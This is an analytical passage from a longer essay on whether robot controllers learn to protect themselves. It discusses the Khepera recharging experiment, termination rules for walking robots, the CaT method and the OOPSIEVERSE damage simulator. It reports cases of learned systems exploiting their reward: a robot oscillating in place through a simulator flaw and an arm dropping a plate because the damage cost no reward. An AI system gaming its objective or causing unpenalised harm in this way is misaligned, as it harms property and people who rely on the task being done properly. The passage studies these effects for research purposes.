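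The Khepera experiment meets two of the conditions for emergent, instrumental self-protection. The score had no term for charge, and recharging developed over the generations. The battery reading was only an input to the network, so the robot could sense a low battery without losing points for it. The scoring even discouraged visits to the charger, since the robot earned no points there and a visit could help its score only by letting it collect points afterwards.

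Nobody tested the remaining condition, that the behaviour should weaken when the harm no longer reduces reward. That would have required a second run in the same arena, with robots able to continue for the full 150 steps on an empty battery. The charger would then be only a patch of floor without points, and robots should evolve to avoid it. The closest comparison is the earlier maze, where the same formula produced circling when there was no battery. But the maze had a different shape and no light tower, and the robot had fewer sensors, so the battery was not the only difference.

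The loss of power was also only simulated. A cable supplied the robot's electricity throughout, and the battery existed only in software. A robot that ran out of charge could physically have kept driving, but the program ended its trial, so this was a designed termination that imitated a physical interruption. Floreano and Mondada simulated the battery because the Khepera's real one lasted about 40 minutes and took another 30 to recharge, and they estimated that the experiment would have taken six years with it. Even with a real battery, the robot would have risked only a loss of power, which recharging reverses. The experiment provides no evidence that a robot would learn to protect its wheels or motors from damage.

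The robot avoided hitting walls, but the score rewarded this directly through the factor (1 − i), so it isn't evidence that the robot learned to protect itself without reward. The same factor made robots drive more cautiously in an earlier experiment in a narrow corridor. According to Mondada and Floreano, they evolved to drive at about 70% of their maximum speed because at full speed they could not always detect a wall before hitting it.

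Godzik and colleagues simulated an obstacle-avoidance task, removed the factor that rewarded avoidance from the score, and ended an attempt whenever the robot hit something. Robots still evolved to avoid collisions. In half of the first runs with one design, however, they did so by staying in place, switching rapidly between forward and backward at top speed. The simulator allowed this because it did not model inertia. To make the robots travel, the researchers had to change the score so that only forward movement counted.

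Floreano and Mondada describe finding the charger and returning in time as "sub-goals created by the agent itself". This is reasonable if a sub-goal is any behaviour that raises the score only through its later effects, but misleading if it suggests that the robot worked out that it needed power. Selection over 240 generations produced the behaviour, and each robot ran with a fixed network. The researchers also supplied a battery sensor, a light to steer by and a floor sensor that could recognise the charger. Because they used only one kind of score, they could not show that staying charged is a convergent instrumental goal, meaning one that serves many different final goals.

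They suggest a follow-up experiment with no fitness function, in which the robots that live longest reproduce. This would be a weaker test of instrumental self-protection, because selection would favour survival itself, and a robot could do as well by parking on the charger as by staying alive in any other way.

### Later physical robots

A later Khepera nearly met the same test while doing a more useful job. *Evolution and Learning in Autonomous Robotic Agents*, by Floreano and Urzelai, describes a controller built from separate modules, including ones for wandering, avoiding obstacles, following the light and recharging. Evolution on the physical robot determined when each module took control. The robot again had a simulated battery, and recharging raised its score only by giving it more time to earn points. After 20 generations, the best robots explored the arena and recharged when necessary.

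Floreano and Urzelai then fitted the robot with a gripper, added modules for handling objects, and awarded half a point for each object it grasped and another half for releasing it outside the arena. After a few more generations, the best robots collected objects and still recharged when they needed to. Collecting objects is closer to the delivery robot's job than driving fast in an empty arena. But engineers had written the modules that steered the robot towards the light and held it still until its battery was full. Only the decision about when to use them evolved, so the behaviour emerged less fully than in the original experiment.

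Clear later examples that evolved on hardware are hard to find, and the time required is a likely reason. Each generation of the original experiment took at least 45 minutes, even though the robot lived less than a minute. *Emergence of Polymorphic Mating Strategies in Robot Colonies* (2014), a study of robots that forage for energy sources, ran its evolution in simulation because running hundreds of generations on physical robots was not feasible. Seth avoided this delay by evolving the network in a noisy simulation and then loading it onto a real robot. His Khepera recharged without hand-written recharging behaviour, but it had learned nothing on the hardware.

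## Do walking robots learn not to fall because a fall ends the episode?

Floreano and Mondada's program ended a trial when the simulated battery ran out. Similarly, trainers of walking robots usually end an episode when the robot falls. Robots trained this way generally learn to stay upright, and in one comparison they learned to walk only under this rule. But ending the episode also changes what the robot practises, so these results don't prove that it avoids falls because of the reward it would lose.

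Most walking robots learn in simulation. Many times a second, the policy receives the angles and speeds of the joints and the height and tilt of the body. It then sets a torque for each joint, or a target angle for a simple motor controller to reach. The reward is usually for moving forward or matching a commanded speed, often with small deductions for effort.

### What counts as a fall

The trainer decides what counts as a fall. In *DeepMimic*, the episode ends when the character's torso or head touches the ground. *Light-Loco-Parkour* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2026) uses more elaborate rules for a 90 cm tall humanoid that learns to cross stairs, narrow beams and stepping stones. The episode ends if the force on the torso exceeds 1 newton or the body's acceleration exceeds 40 m/s². While the robot is tilted more than 63° from upright, each time step has a 1% chance of ending the episode.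 At 50 time steps per second, the robot has two seconds on average to catch itself, and one that takes one second to recover has about a 60% chance of continuing.

The episode also ends if a joint turns faster than 50 radians per second, but the software treats this as a timeout, so the robot does not lose its future reward. The robot therefore has a reason to keep its torso off the ground but no such reason to keep its joints below that speed, although a fall or an overly fast joint could damage a real machine.

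Rules that end an episode based on height can miss a fall. Qiu, Yang and Cygan (*Reset Dependence Is Embodied*, 2026) point out that the standard simulated robot Ant ends its episode when its torso drops below 0.2 metres. Its torso has a radius of 0.25 metres, so an Ant lying on the floor is still above the limit. For Hopper, Walker2d and Humanoid, which stand on one or two legs, the limit is between 56% and 71% of the starting height, so a robot that collapses will cross it.

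### Why ending the episode helps

*DeepMimic* gives two reasons for ending an episode when the character falls. First, the character loses future reward. Second, ending the episode keeps the training data from filling with failed attempts to get up. Early in training, a character that has fallen rarely gets up again, so if it falls one second into a 20-second episode and the simulation continues, 95% of the data shows it struggling on the ground. Much of the network's capacity is then used on situations that don't help it learn to walk.

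The researchers trained characters to copy recorded human movements, some with the rule that a fall ends the episode and some without it. They then tested all the characters without the rule. Each score is a share of the highest possible return, and most scores come from a single training run.

| Movement | Trained with termination | Trained without termination |
|---|---|---|
| Walk | 0.980 | 0.974 |
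| Spinning kick | 0.848 | 0.358 |
| Sideflip | 0.823 | 0.355 |
| Backflip | 0.791 | 0.379 |

The walking character hardly needed the rule that a fall ends the episode. Its reward depended on how closely it matched a recording of a person walking, including the positions of the hands, feet and centre of mass, so falling immediately reduced its reward. Each training episode also began at a random moment in the recording, which guaranteed some practice in good walking postures.

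With acrobatic movements, however, a character could end up lying on the ground and miming the movement if falls didn't end the episode. Joint angles and joint speeds made up three quarters of the imitation reward, and a character can match some of those lying down.

*Visualizing Movement Control Optimization Landscapes* shows the same effect in a pendulum system simple enough to plot completely. The controller has one number to tune. A value of about −0.1 balances the pendulum, but a false optimum lies near 0, where the controller saves effort by letting the pendulum hang down. The paper compares this to a humanoid resting on the ground. Ending the episode once the pendulum tilts past 2 radians (115°) removes the false optimum, because the episode ends before the pendulum can hang down.

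If the controller receives only penalties, ending the episode at a fall encourages it to tip over, because the penalties then stop. A survival bonus or an extra penalty on the final step can correct this.

The comparison in *DeepMimic* changed the reward and the data together. A trainer would have to vary them separately to find out how much of a walker's caution comes from lost reward. In one training run, a fallen robot could stay on the ground with zero reward until time runs out. It would lose the same reward as under termination, but the useless data from lying on the ground would return. In another run, the simulator could reset the robot after a fall but treat the fall as a timeout. This would keep out the useless data and remove the automatic loss of future reward. The result would be hard to interpret, though, because the algorithm would have to estimate the value of lying on the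 ground from robots that never stay there.

### Learning to walk without a survival bonus

A survival bonus also makes the effect of termination harder to isolate, because it directly rewards the robot for staying up. The cleanest test of termination without such a bonus is in *Safe Exploration by Solving Early Terminated MDP* (Sun, Xu and colleagues, 2021), which studies robots that must obey a safety constraint and ends the episode whenever the robot breaks it.

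They call a constraint *loose* if the best policy would obey it anyway, and *tight* if obeying it changes the best policy. A rule against falling is loose for a walker because it moves forward fastest by staying on its feet. A rule against crossing lava is tight if the shortest path to the goal runs through the lava.

Even a loose constraint can speed up learning. Sun and colleagues prove this for a simplified task with a finite number of situations and no chance events, in which a robot that enters an unsafe situation can never leave the unsafe ones. They measure the reward that a learner misses, compared with the best policy, while it is still learning. In the worst case, this loss grows with the number of situations the learner has to explore. Termination replaces all the unsafe situations with a single one, "episode over". If there are N situations and U of them are unsafe, the worst-case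 loss without termination is at least

N/(N − U + 1)

times the loss with it. With 1,000 situations, of which 600 have the robot on the ground, the ratio is about 2.5. The gain in this proof comes from having less to explore, and would exist even if the robot needed no deterrent.

Sun and colleagues then trained Hopper, Walker and Humanoid with and without termination. They removed the survival bonus during training because, without termination, every robot would collect the full bonus (1,000 points per episode for Hopper and Walker, 5,000 for Humanoid) whether it stood or lay down. They used a standard algorithm, TD3, and a variant that also receives the robot's last few steps as input. Both algorithms learned to walk on all three bodies with termination, but on none without it.

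So these robots learned to stay up without being rewarded for it. A hopper on its side moves forward slowly, if at all, so it loses task reward even if the episode continues. That loss was not enough by itself, and the robots whose episodes continued after a fall did not learn to walk. Sun and colleagues attribute the benefit of ending the episode to the smaller range of situations the robots face. That fits their proof, but the experiment can't rule out the lost reward as a cause, because ending the episode again changed both.

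The researchers also subtracted one point each time a robot fell. A skilled robot that earns a point per step, with a discount factor γ of 0.99, already loses 100 points of discounted future reward when a fall ends the episode, so the penalty adds only 1%. A beginner earns almost nothing, so the penalty could be most of what it loses by falling.

### How large a survival bonus should be

In another simulator, ending the episode at a fall was not enough to teach a robot to stay upright without a survival bonus. Reda, Tao and van de Panne (2020), in *Learning to Locomote*, trained the two-legged Walker2D with bonuses of 0, 1 and 5 points per step. A fall always ended the episode. They trained it ten times with each bonus and tested every policy without the bonus, to compare them fairly. With a bonus of 1, the robot walked. With no bonus, it tended to fall forward, and with a bonus of 5, it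 kept its balance but never took a step.

A simple calculation reproduces this pattern. Suppose a robot that stands still earns only the bonus, b points per step, and a robot that walks earns one point more. If an attempt to start walking ends in an immediate fall with probability p, the returns are

standing still: b/(1 − γ)

trying to walk: (1 − p)(b + 1)/(1 − γ).

Trying to walk is better than standing still if p < 1/(b + 1), where p is the risk of falling and b is the bonus. With a bonus of 5, the robot should try only if the risk is below 17%, which is unlikely early in training. With a bonus of 1, the limit is 50%. With no bonus, the robot should accept any risk, because standing still earns nothing. Even a forward fall earns a little reward, since the body moves forward as it falls.

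The result for a bonus of 0 seems to conflict with that of Sun and colleagues, whose robots, also trained with TD3, learned to walk without a bonus. One possible reason is that their robots lost a point for each fall. Another is that Walker2D's reward includes deductions for effort, unnecessary collisions and joints near their limits, so an unskilled robot might lose points on most steps and benefit from ending the episode early, as the pendulum did. Both explanations are conjectures, but a trainer could test the first by adding the one-point deduction to the task that Reda and colleagues used.

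The right bonus also depends on how easy it is to stand still. Reda and colleagues found that robots were more likely to get stuck standing when the policy set target angles instead of torques. One fixed set of target angles can hold the robot upright, so a policy can collect the bonus almost as soon as training starts. Walker2D was especially prone to this. The researchers avoided this by first training the robot from a wider range of starting postures.

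### Some bodies need the rule more than others

Hopper, Walker and Humanoid are only three bodies, and all of them topple easily. Qiu and colleagues tested 100 simulated bodies that an earlier project had evolved to move fast on flat ground, cross uneven terrain, or push a box across uneven terrain. All of them learned the same new task of walking forward on flat ground. The reward was forward speed minus a small penalty for effort, with no survival bonus.

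The researchers trained each body under three rules for ending an episode. The first ended it when the torso fell below 20% of its starting height, and the second when it fell below 50%. The third ignored falls and ended the episode only at the time limit or if the torso rose too high. The researchers did three training runs for each combination, which produced 900 policies, and scored all of them under the 20% rule.

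Without any rule against falling, the bodies evolved for flat ground earned on average 45% less reward per step than with the 20% limit. The drop was 28% for the box pushers and 16% for the bodies evolved for uneven terrain. According to Qiu and colleagues, the robots earned less because they walked more slowly, not because they had stopped moving. So robots don't always need termination to learn to walk, even without a survival bonus.

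Body shape may explain why Sun and colleagues' three robots did so much worse. Among the 100 bodies, taller ones tended to lose more reward without the rule, and those with more limbs attached to the torso tended to lose less. A low robot with several legs can stumble and keep going, while a hopper that has fallen over is unlikely to hop again. The two experiments also used different learning algorithms, which could account for some or all of the difference.

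The choice of rule also affected which bodies ranked best. The rankings under the 50% limit and under no limit had a correlation of only 0.21, compared with about 0.89 if they had differed only through random variation between training runs. When trained with the 50% limit, the five best bodies from the 20% limit earned only 49% as much reward as the five best from the 50% limit. An engineer who picks a design after training with frequent resets may therefore pick one that copes poorly on hardware, where a robot that falls is not automatically reset to standing.

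These limits are also poor measures of harm. For the 28 shortest bodies, the 20% limit was below the height of a torso resting on the floor, so lying down did not end the episode. The 50% limit, in contrast, could be too high. Every episode began with a short drop to the floor, and 45 bodies dropped below this limit within a second if they did nothing. For 11 bodies, episodes under this limit averaged less than 0.4 seconds even after training.

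Qiu and colleagues also tried ending the episode when the torso touched the ground. How strongly a body responded to this rule correlated only weakly (0.19) with how strongly it responded to the height limit. A robot learns to avoid whatever event the rule detects, and two reasonable definitions of a fall can affect the same body quite differently.

### Is staying upright a form of self-protection?

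A walking robot that never falls may simply be good at walking, because it has to stay upright to do its job, just as the delivery robot has to keep its wheels on the floor. The rule against falling is a loose constraint because obeying it doesn't make the finished policy worse at its task. Falls in these simulators cause no damage, so a robot can learn to avoid them without any information about which impacts would harm a real body.

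A robot can also learn to keep its balance in the situations it has practised but have little ability to regain it elsewhere. Reda and colleagues trained Walker2D from almost the same standing posture every time, and it scored 2,459 points when tested from there. When they started it with each joint at a random angle within 30% of its limits, it scored 644. A robot trained from those varied postures scored 2,359 on the same test.

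Some walkers recover from disturbances they never met in training. In *DeepMimic*, the running character stayed up after a 0.2-second forward push of 720 newtons, and the walking character after one of 240 newtons. These pushes would change the speed of a 45 kg body by about 3.2 and 1.1 metres per second. The paper suggests that the characters learned to recover because their actions varied randomly during training. But regaining balance also lets a character resume earning its imitation reward, so the recovery could serve the task alone.

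Better evidence would come from a situation in which the robot has to choose between staying up and making progress.

### Robots that stop in front of an obstacle

Chen and colleagues report that on the hardest terrain, such as stepping stones and balance beams, a policy trained from scratch tends to stop in front of the obstacle to avoid falling. With the usual reward for matching the commanded speed, the robot never learns to cross.

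The reward function helps explain why. The humanoid earns up to 2 points per step for matching the commanded speed, up to 2 for matching the commanded turning rate and up to 1.1 for holding its torso upright. If the command is to walk straight ahead, a robot that stands still in front of the stones loses only the points for speed and can still earn 3.1 of the 5.1 available.

The calculation for Walker2D also applies here. If H is the robot's reward per step for halting and C is its reward per step for crossing and walking on, crossing is worth the risk when the probability of a fall is below 1 − H/C. The table assumes that a halted robot gets no reward for speed, and it leaves out the deductions.

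| Rewards counted | Halting, points per step | Crossing, points per step | Highest fall risk worth taking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Speed and turning | 2.0 | 4.0 | 50% |
| Speed, turning and upright posture | 3.1 | 5.1 | 39% |
| The same, plus a bonus for advancing | 3.1 | 6.6 | 53% |

A robot that is new to stepping stones probably falls more often than any of these limits allow, so it does best to stop. But if it stops, it gets no practice at crossing, and its risk of falling stays high. Training therefore never produces a skilled robot, which might cross safely and earn more reward.

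Chen and colleagues' remedy, included in the last row of the table, was to add 1.5 points for every step on which the robot's forward speed is between 30% and 150% of the commanded speed. The bonus makes crossing more valuable and also rewards slow, careful steps that score poorly on exact speed matching. Other projects reward the robot for getting closer to a target position, but this humanoid does not track its position. For climbing and vaulting, the researchers could define a target relative to the obstacle, and they added a reward for approaching a point beyond it, partly to keep the robot from stalling.

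The halting robots are stronger evidence of self-protection than walkers that merely stay upright, because they give up task reward to avoid a fall. They are still not a clear case of instrumental self-protection. They earn reward for upright posture, which encourages standing much as a survival bonus would. The reward function also deducts points when a foot overhangs a hole or an edge, and when any part other than the feet touches something. Both deductions discourage crossing stepping stones, even for a robot that would never fall. Training without the posture reward and these deductions would show whether losing future task reward is enough to make the robot stop.

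The first row of the table suggests that it could be, at least for a clumsy robot, because turning as commanded is part of the task and a halted robot still earns reward for it. The command can also change during an episode, so a robot that stays on its feet in front of the stones may soon be told to walk somewhere easier, where it can earn the full reward again.

Without such prospects, a robot has no reason to stop. If it earned points only for forward progress and the stones were the only way forward, it would earn nothing by halting, so it would lose nothing if it tried to cross and fell. Likewise, if every route led past the stairs, the delivery robot would do best to take the risk.

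## Can ending the episode replace a penalty for damage?

A trainer can end an episode when the robot falls, because even a clumsy robot usually stays up for a moment. It is harder to end episodes for motor strain, because a beginner strains its motors on almost every step and would never get any practice. *CaT* (Constraints as Terminations; Chane-Sane, Leziart et al., 2024) solved this by making each violation cut off only a share of the future reward. The robot learned to respect its motor limits with no penalty term for exceeding them.

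### Cutting off a share of the future

Chane-Sane and colleagues trained Solo-12, a light four-legged robot with 12 motors, in simulation and rewarded it for following commanded speeds and turning rates. They also set more than 60 limits. Some protect the hardware: no joint may apply more than 3 newton-metres of torque, no foot may hit the ground with more than 50 newtons, and the knees and body may not collide with anything. Others control how the robot walks, such as how many feet it keeps on the ground.

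On every step, the software computes a termination probability δ between 0 and 1. The policy then maximises the expected value of

(1 − δ₁)r₁ + γ(1 − δ₁)(1 − δ₂)r₂ + γ²(1 − δ₁)(1 − δ₂)(1 − δ₃)r₃ + …

If the robot stays within its limits, every δ is 0 and this is the ordinary return. A violation shrinks the reward for that step and for all later ones. The simulation continues, so the robot can practise getting back within its limits.

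The size of δ depends on the size of the violation:

δ = the largest value, over all limits i, of pᵢ × min(cᵢ/mᵢ, 1).

Here cᵢ is the amount by which the robot exceeds limit i, or 0 if it doesn't. The scale mᵢ is a running average of the largest recent violations of that limit, and pᵢ is the highest δ that the limit can produce. If p is 0.25 for torque and m is 2 newton-metres, a torque of 4 newton-metres, which is 1 over the limit, gives a δ of 0.125. If the robot improves until m is 1, the same torque gives a δ of 0.25, so the pressure to stay within the limit doesn't fade as violations get smaller.

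For *hard* limits, which cover collisions and foot forces, p is 1. For *soft* limits, which include torque, p rises from 0.05 to 0.25 during training.

A robot that earns one point per step with γ = 0.99 has a return of 100 points. A single step with δ = 0.25 reduces that to 75. If the robot violates a limit on every step, the cuts compound and its return is (1 − δ)/(1 − γ(1 − δ)).

| δ on every step | Return |
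|---|---|
| 0 | 100 |
| 0.01 | 49.7 |
| 0.05 | 16.0 |
| 0.25 | 2.9 |
| 1 | 0 |

### Why the abrupt version learned nothing

Chane-Sane and colleagues compared four methods on flat ground in simulation, with four training runs each. N-P3O is their reproduction of a penalty-based method. *Not Only Rewards But Also Constraints* (Kim, Oh and colleagues, 2023) describes the original P3O as applying a penalty that grows in proportion to the violation and disappears once the robot is within the limit.

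| Method | Total reward | Time with a joint over the torque limit |
|---|---|---|
| CaT | 682.9 | 0.5% |
| N-P3O | 593.2 | 8% |
| All limits hard | 0 | – |
| Episode ends at every violation | 0 | – |

In ten seconds of walking, the robot trained with CaT would exceed the torque limit for 0.05 seconds and the one trained with N-P3O for 0.8 seconds. The comparison is not perfectly controlled. N-P3O had difficulty converging with the limits on foot timing and foot contacts, so the researchers turned those limits into rewards.

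Chane-Sane and colleagues suggest that the abrupt version failed because an untrained robot always breaks some limit. Its return is then 0 whether it exceeds the torque limit by a little or a lot, so small improvements don't raise its return. With a soft limit and p = 0.05, a robot that violates the limit as badly as possible on every step still keeps 16 of its 100 points, and it can increase its score by walking better or straining less. By the time p reaches 0.25, it has learned to walk and can handle stricter limits. Sun and colleagues' walkers could learn under abrupt termination, probably because their only limit was falling and they did not fall on the first step.

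Grading the violations is not enough on its own, and the low starting value of p seems to matter as much. Under the formula as written, the version with only hard limits also graded violations, since a violation half as large as the recent maximum gives a δ of 0.5. But with more than 60 limits, at least one violation was probably near its recent maximum on most early steps, which would have cut off nearly all the reward.

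### Transfer to the real robot

The researchers loaded the policies onto a real Solo-12 without further training. Motion-capture cameras tracked the robot's position so the software could supply the heights of the surrounding terrain. Each version had four policies, and each policy attempted each obstacle ten times.

| Version | Stairs, forwards | Stairs, sideways | Slope | Platform | Time over torque limit |
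|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Following commands earns reward | 100% | 42.5% | 97.5% | 77.5% | 0.5% |
| Following commands is itself a limit | 97.5% | 85% | 95% | 85% | 1.7% |
| Reward, with walking-style limits always on | 50% | 40% | 30% | 17.5% | 3.7% |

The first version kept its torque as low as it had in simulation, even though the obstacles were harder than flat ground. But it often would not climb the stairs sideways, where the terrain heights gave it less information. In the second version, failing to follow the command also cut off future reward, so the robot could no longer avoid that loss by standing still. It climbed the stairs twice as often as the first, but exceeded its torque limit there 1.8% of the time, compared with 0.3%. Like the humanoid that stopped in front of stepping stones, the first robot gave up some task reward where an attempt risked losing more.

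The third version shows that extra limits can increase strain. The first two versions switched off the walking-style limits on rough ground, but the third still had to keep its body horizontal, which is incompatible with climbing. It failed more often and overloaded its motors more.

### Has the advantage over penalties held up?

In *SoloParkour*, Chane-Sane, Amigo and colleagues (2024) extended the method to a robot with a depth camera. They first trained a policy that received exact terrain heights, then used its experience to help train a second policy from camera images. The real robot climbed a 40 cm step, about 1.5 times its own height, in 85% of attempts. It leapt a 35 cm gap in 70% of attempts and crawled under an obstacle 20 cm above the ground in every attempt.

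In successful simulated runs, the robot exceeded the tested torque limits less than 4% of the time on most obstacles. When the researchers dropped the limits from the second stage of training, the robot got further but exceeded them much more often. This shows that the cuts in reward restrained the robot, but the comparison did not include a penalty.

*LoComposition* (Kordos, Franz and colleagues, 2026) compared versions of a training setup that differed only in how they treated the robot's operating limits. In each version, a quadruped, the Unitree Go2, learned to cross rough terrain in simulation, with the same reward for following commands and the same deduction for mechanical power.

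| Treatment of limits | Training runs | Time over the most-violated limit | Terrain level reached |
|---|---|---|---|
| Graded termination, as in CaT | 12 | 0.50% | 3.11 |
| Penalty subtracted from reward | 3 | 1.9% | 3.01 |
| None | 12 | 53.4% | 2.5 |

The robot trained with a penalty exceeded its 20 newton-metre torque limit about 15 times as often as the one trained with termination, by as much as 37.8 newton-metres. It also crossed slightly less difficult terrain and used more energy.

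This supports the earlier result, but the penalty was a weak baseline. Kordos and colleagues tried three weights, only one of which produced a stable gait, and they applied the same weight to every limit in its own units. Exceeding the acceleration limit by 100 radians per second squared was therefore penalized 100 times as heavily as exceeding the torque limit by 1 newton-metre. CaT avoids this problem by dividing each violation by the recent maximum for that limit. A penalty with the same scaling might do much better, so the experiment shows an advantage only over simple penalties. The choice of method also remains open. *ECO* (2026), which trains humanoids to walk efficiently, compared several ways of enforcing limits and chose one that adjusts the weight of a penalty during training.

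Termination also does not guarantee that a real robot will stay within its limits. Without the deduction for mechanical power, the Go2 exceeded its limits 0.86% of the time in simulation but 14% to 16% of the time on two real obstacle courses. It had learned a bounding gait that left all four feet off the ground about a quarter of the time. Kordos and colleagues found in simulation that a control delay of 20 milliseconds badly disrupted this gait. With the deduction, the robot learned to trot and exceeded its limits at most 1.2% of the time on the same courses.

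Another weakness is that termination gives the least protection where violations are hardest to avoid, because the reward a robot loses through a violation depends on how much it still expects to receive. In the example above, a robot that otherwise stays within its limits loses 25 points from one step with δ = 0.25. A robot that will keep violating its limits on every later step expects a return of only 2.9 points, so it loses about 1 point from the same violation. An ordinary penalty would deduct the same amount from both robots.

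*Stochastic Decision Horizons for Survival-Based Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (Milosevic, Franz and colleagues, 2026) analyses this difference mathematically. It shows that graded termination constrains the probability of "surviving" without a cut-off, not the total amount of violation, which can in general grow without bound while that probability stays the same. The researchers also tested their versions of the method on eight simulated tasks designed around a budget for total violations. One version achieved the best overall balance between reward and violations. On the CarButton task, however, another version, tested at several fixed settings, either exceeded the budget or lost most of its reward. A budget suits harm that accumulates, such as wear on a gearbox, so a penalty or an explicit running total may work better for that kind of harm.

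Combining termination with penalties can also weaken the penalties. Belmonte-Baeza, Cazorla and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Safety-Constrained Whole-Body Loco-Manipulation for Lunar Surface Operations*, train a simulated quadruped with an arm to work on the Moon. They point out that multiplying the whole reward by 1 − δ also shrinks any penalties inside it. A deduction of 2 points for wasting power becomes 1.5 points when δ is 0.25 and disappears when δ is 1, so the robot loses fewer points for wasting power while it is breaking a limit. They replaced such deductions with rewards that are never negative. *SoloParkour* kept its rewards from going negative by adding a survival bonus of 0.5 points per step and raising any negative total to zero. Without a measure like these, a robot that expects to lose points could gain by breaking a limit, much as a robot with negative rewards can gain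 by driving off the stairs.

### A disguised penalty or a simulated breakdown?

One argument for calling CaT a disguised penalty is that the trainers decide how much strain is too much. Chane-Sane and colleagues set a torque limit of 3 newton-metres, had the simulator measure every excess, and chose how strongly the robot should respond, although nothing in the simulated robot wears out at 3.1 newton-metres. The learner receives detailed information about strain on the body. This is in substance a damage signal, even though it enters through δ instead of a sensor input or a reward term.

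The effect on the return also supports this reading. A step with termination probability δ lowers the robot's return by δ(r + γV) points, where V is the value of the next situation. This is the same hidden penalty as for a breakdown, except that the trainer sets the probability and the robot also loses part of its current reward. *Smoothness as a Constraint for Stable Humanoid Locomotion* (2026) groups CaT with a type of penalty because both give the robot a learning signal only after it has crossed a limit.

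The method is also not specific to harm. Chane-Sane and colleagues used the same formula to make the robot crouch, to control how many feet touched the ground, and to define the task of following commands. A robot that keeps two feet on the ground because its reward is cut otherwise is not protecting itself, and the same mechanism makes it spare its motors.

However, the trainer can't choose the size of this penalty. It is a share of the reward the robot can still earn, as the loss from a real breakdown would be. After its last parcel, the delivery robot would therefore have no reason to spare its motors, whether it was trained with CaT or its motors could really burn out, whereas an explicit penalty for damage would still give it a reason.

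δ could represent the probability that a motor fails. If a torque of 4 newton-metres destroyed the motor on one step in a thousand, and the robot received no reward after that, then setting δ to 0.001 would give the same expected return as simulating the failure. Ending the episode would imitate a physical interruption, as the simulated battery did in Floreano and Mondada's experiment.

But CaT's termination probabilities don't describe how often real motors fail. The policy acts 50 times a second, so if δ stayed at 0.25, the robot would have less than a one-in-a-million chance of lasting one second. The researchers chose these values because they helped the robot learn, and the same torque produces a different δ as training progresses. Milosevic and colleagues likewise write that termination in their model "should be distinguished from physical system failure".

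The first reading puts CaT close to an explicit damage penalty, and the second puts it close to physical interruption. It fits best between them, under designed termination, because the trainer defines the harm but the robot avoids it only to keep its task reward. *SoloParkour* also uses a survival bonus, so its robot gains from avoiding termination even when it makes no progress. In both cases, termination replaces the penalty, but the trainer still decides what counts as damage.

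That judgement can miss a source of damage. Chane-Sane and colleagues report that their parkour robot stayed within its motor limits but probably drew more current than its batteries could supply, which likely damaged them during the experiments. They had not anticipated the problem, so they had not set a limit on current or modelled the battery in the simulator. If a simulated battery had failed under the load and the failure had stopped the robot from earning reward, the robot could have learned to draw less current without a set limit.

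## What happens when damage costs the robot no reward?

Chane-Sane and colleagues' parkour robot probably damaged its batteries because drawing too much current had not reduced its reward in simulation. The same can happen with any harm that leaves the reward unchanged, however severe, and a robot may cause a lot of such harm if that saves time.

Some simulators measure harm without letting it affect the task. Researchers can then compare how much a robot earned with how much it broke.

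### A health score for robots and objects

In *OOPSIEVERSE*, Balaji, Bahety and colleagues (2026) added a health score to two existing simulators of household tasks. Every object they track, including the robot, starts with 100 points. The software scores each rigid part separately, and an object's health is the lowest of those scores, so a robot with one crushed finger counts as badly damaged even if the rest is intact.

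On each step, the software subtracts points for mechanical damage, extreme temperatures and contact with liquids. To calculate mechanical damage, it splits the contact forces on a part into F∥, which acts along the direction in which the part is accelerating, and F⊥, which acts across it. A knock produces mostly F∥, and squeezing or steady pressure produces mostly F⊥. The damage is then

load = αF∥ + βF⊥

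damage = Λ × max(load − threshold, 0).

The constants depend on the object. A plate has α = 1, β = 0.5, a threshold of 50 and Λ = 10. If forces are in newtons, a knock of 60 newtons exceeds the threshold by 10, takes 100 points from the plate and destroys it in one step.

The robot is much tougher. It has α = 0.01, β = 1, a threshold of 70 and Λ = 0.2, so the same knock produces a load of only 0.6 and does no damage. Only a knock of more than 7,000 newtons would reduce the robot's health. But steady pressure counts in full, so a squeeze of 170 newtons removes 20 points of health per step. A trainer who relied on these settings would probably miss most of the damage that collisions do to a real arm.

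Heat and liquids work similarly, although only one of the two simulators models them. The robot loses one point per step for every degree above 40. When more than ten particles of liquid touch a part, the robot also loses 10 points per step for each particle over ten.

The health score does not change the physics of the task, so a robot with no health left moves as well as it did at full health. A trainer can give the robot its health as an input, subtract lost health from the reward, or end the episode when health runs out. If the trainer does none of these, damage does not affect what the robot learns.

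### The dropped plate

Balaji and colleagues tested this with a robot arm that starts by holding a plate above a counter and has to place it in a target area. The arm learned from scratch, without demonstrations. On every step it lost points in proportion to the distance from the goal, and it got a large bonus for success. One version learned from this task reward alone, while the other also lost two points for each point of damage.

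| Reward | Task completed safely |
|---|---|
| Task reward only | Almost 0% |
| Task reward and damage penalty | Over 80% |

An attempt counted as safe if it succeeded and left every object with more than 95 points of health. The robot trained on task reward alone learned to drop the plate, because dropping it was the quickest way to bring it closer to the goal.

The bonus also favoured speed. In a related task, Balaji and colleagues set the bonus at 300 points and the discount factor at 0.99, so finishing ten steps sooner is worth about 29 points. The first version has no penalty for breaking the plate. In the second, their formula deducts 200 points if the plate loses all its health, so the robot gets more reward by lowering it gently.

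The plate example shows that a robot can learn a destructive shortcut when the damage doesn't change its reward. It doesn't test self-protection, because the plate, like the delivery robot's parcel, is not part of the robot.

The penalty also helped robots that already had some skill. Balaji and colleagues first trained a policy to copy 50 human demonstrations of moving a cup of water near a laptop. Half of the demonstrations were unsafe. The policy always completed the task, but safely only 20% of the time. After further training with a damage penalty, it completed the task safely every time. Ruining the laptop ended the episode and brought a large deduction. Without that deduction, the robot might have ruined the laptop to stop losing points on every step.

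A third test used a policy that placed a cereal box on a shelf of fragile objects. The researchers left this policy unchanged and trained a second network to steer it, which raised the rate of safe completion only from 13% to 33%.

### When the robot harms itself

None of these reinforcement-learning tests focuses on harm to the robot. Two other tasks come closer, because Balaji and colleagues list only one damageable object in each and expect the robot to be damaged.

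In the first task, the robot wipes a counter and can damage itself by pressing too hard. A policy trained on all the human demonstrations completed the task every time, but only 35% of its attempts were safe. In the other 65%, the robot probably lost at least 5 points of health. In the second task, the robot lights wood and can burn itself. Balaji and colleagues tested GR00T, a general manipulation model from Nvidia that turns camera images and instructions into movements. It succeeded in 60% of attempts, but never without damage, and average health was 8 out of 100.

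They also tried GR00T on several kitchen tasks.

| Task | Completed | Completed without damage |
|---|---|---|
| Open a microwave door | 92% | 4% |
| Turn on a microwave | 92% | 12% |
| Turn on a stove | 88% | 8% |
| Open a single door | 92% | 32% |

These scores can include harm to the appliance or door as well as to the robot. The test was also stricter than the one for the plate, since any damage made an attempt count as unsafe.

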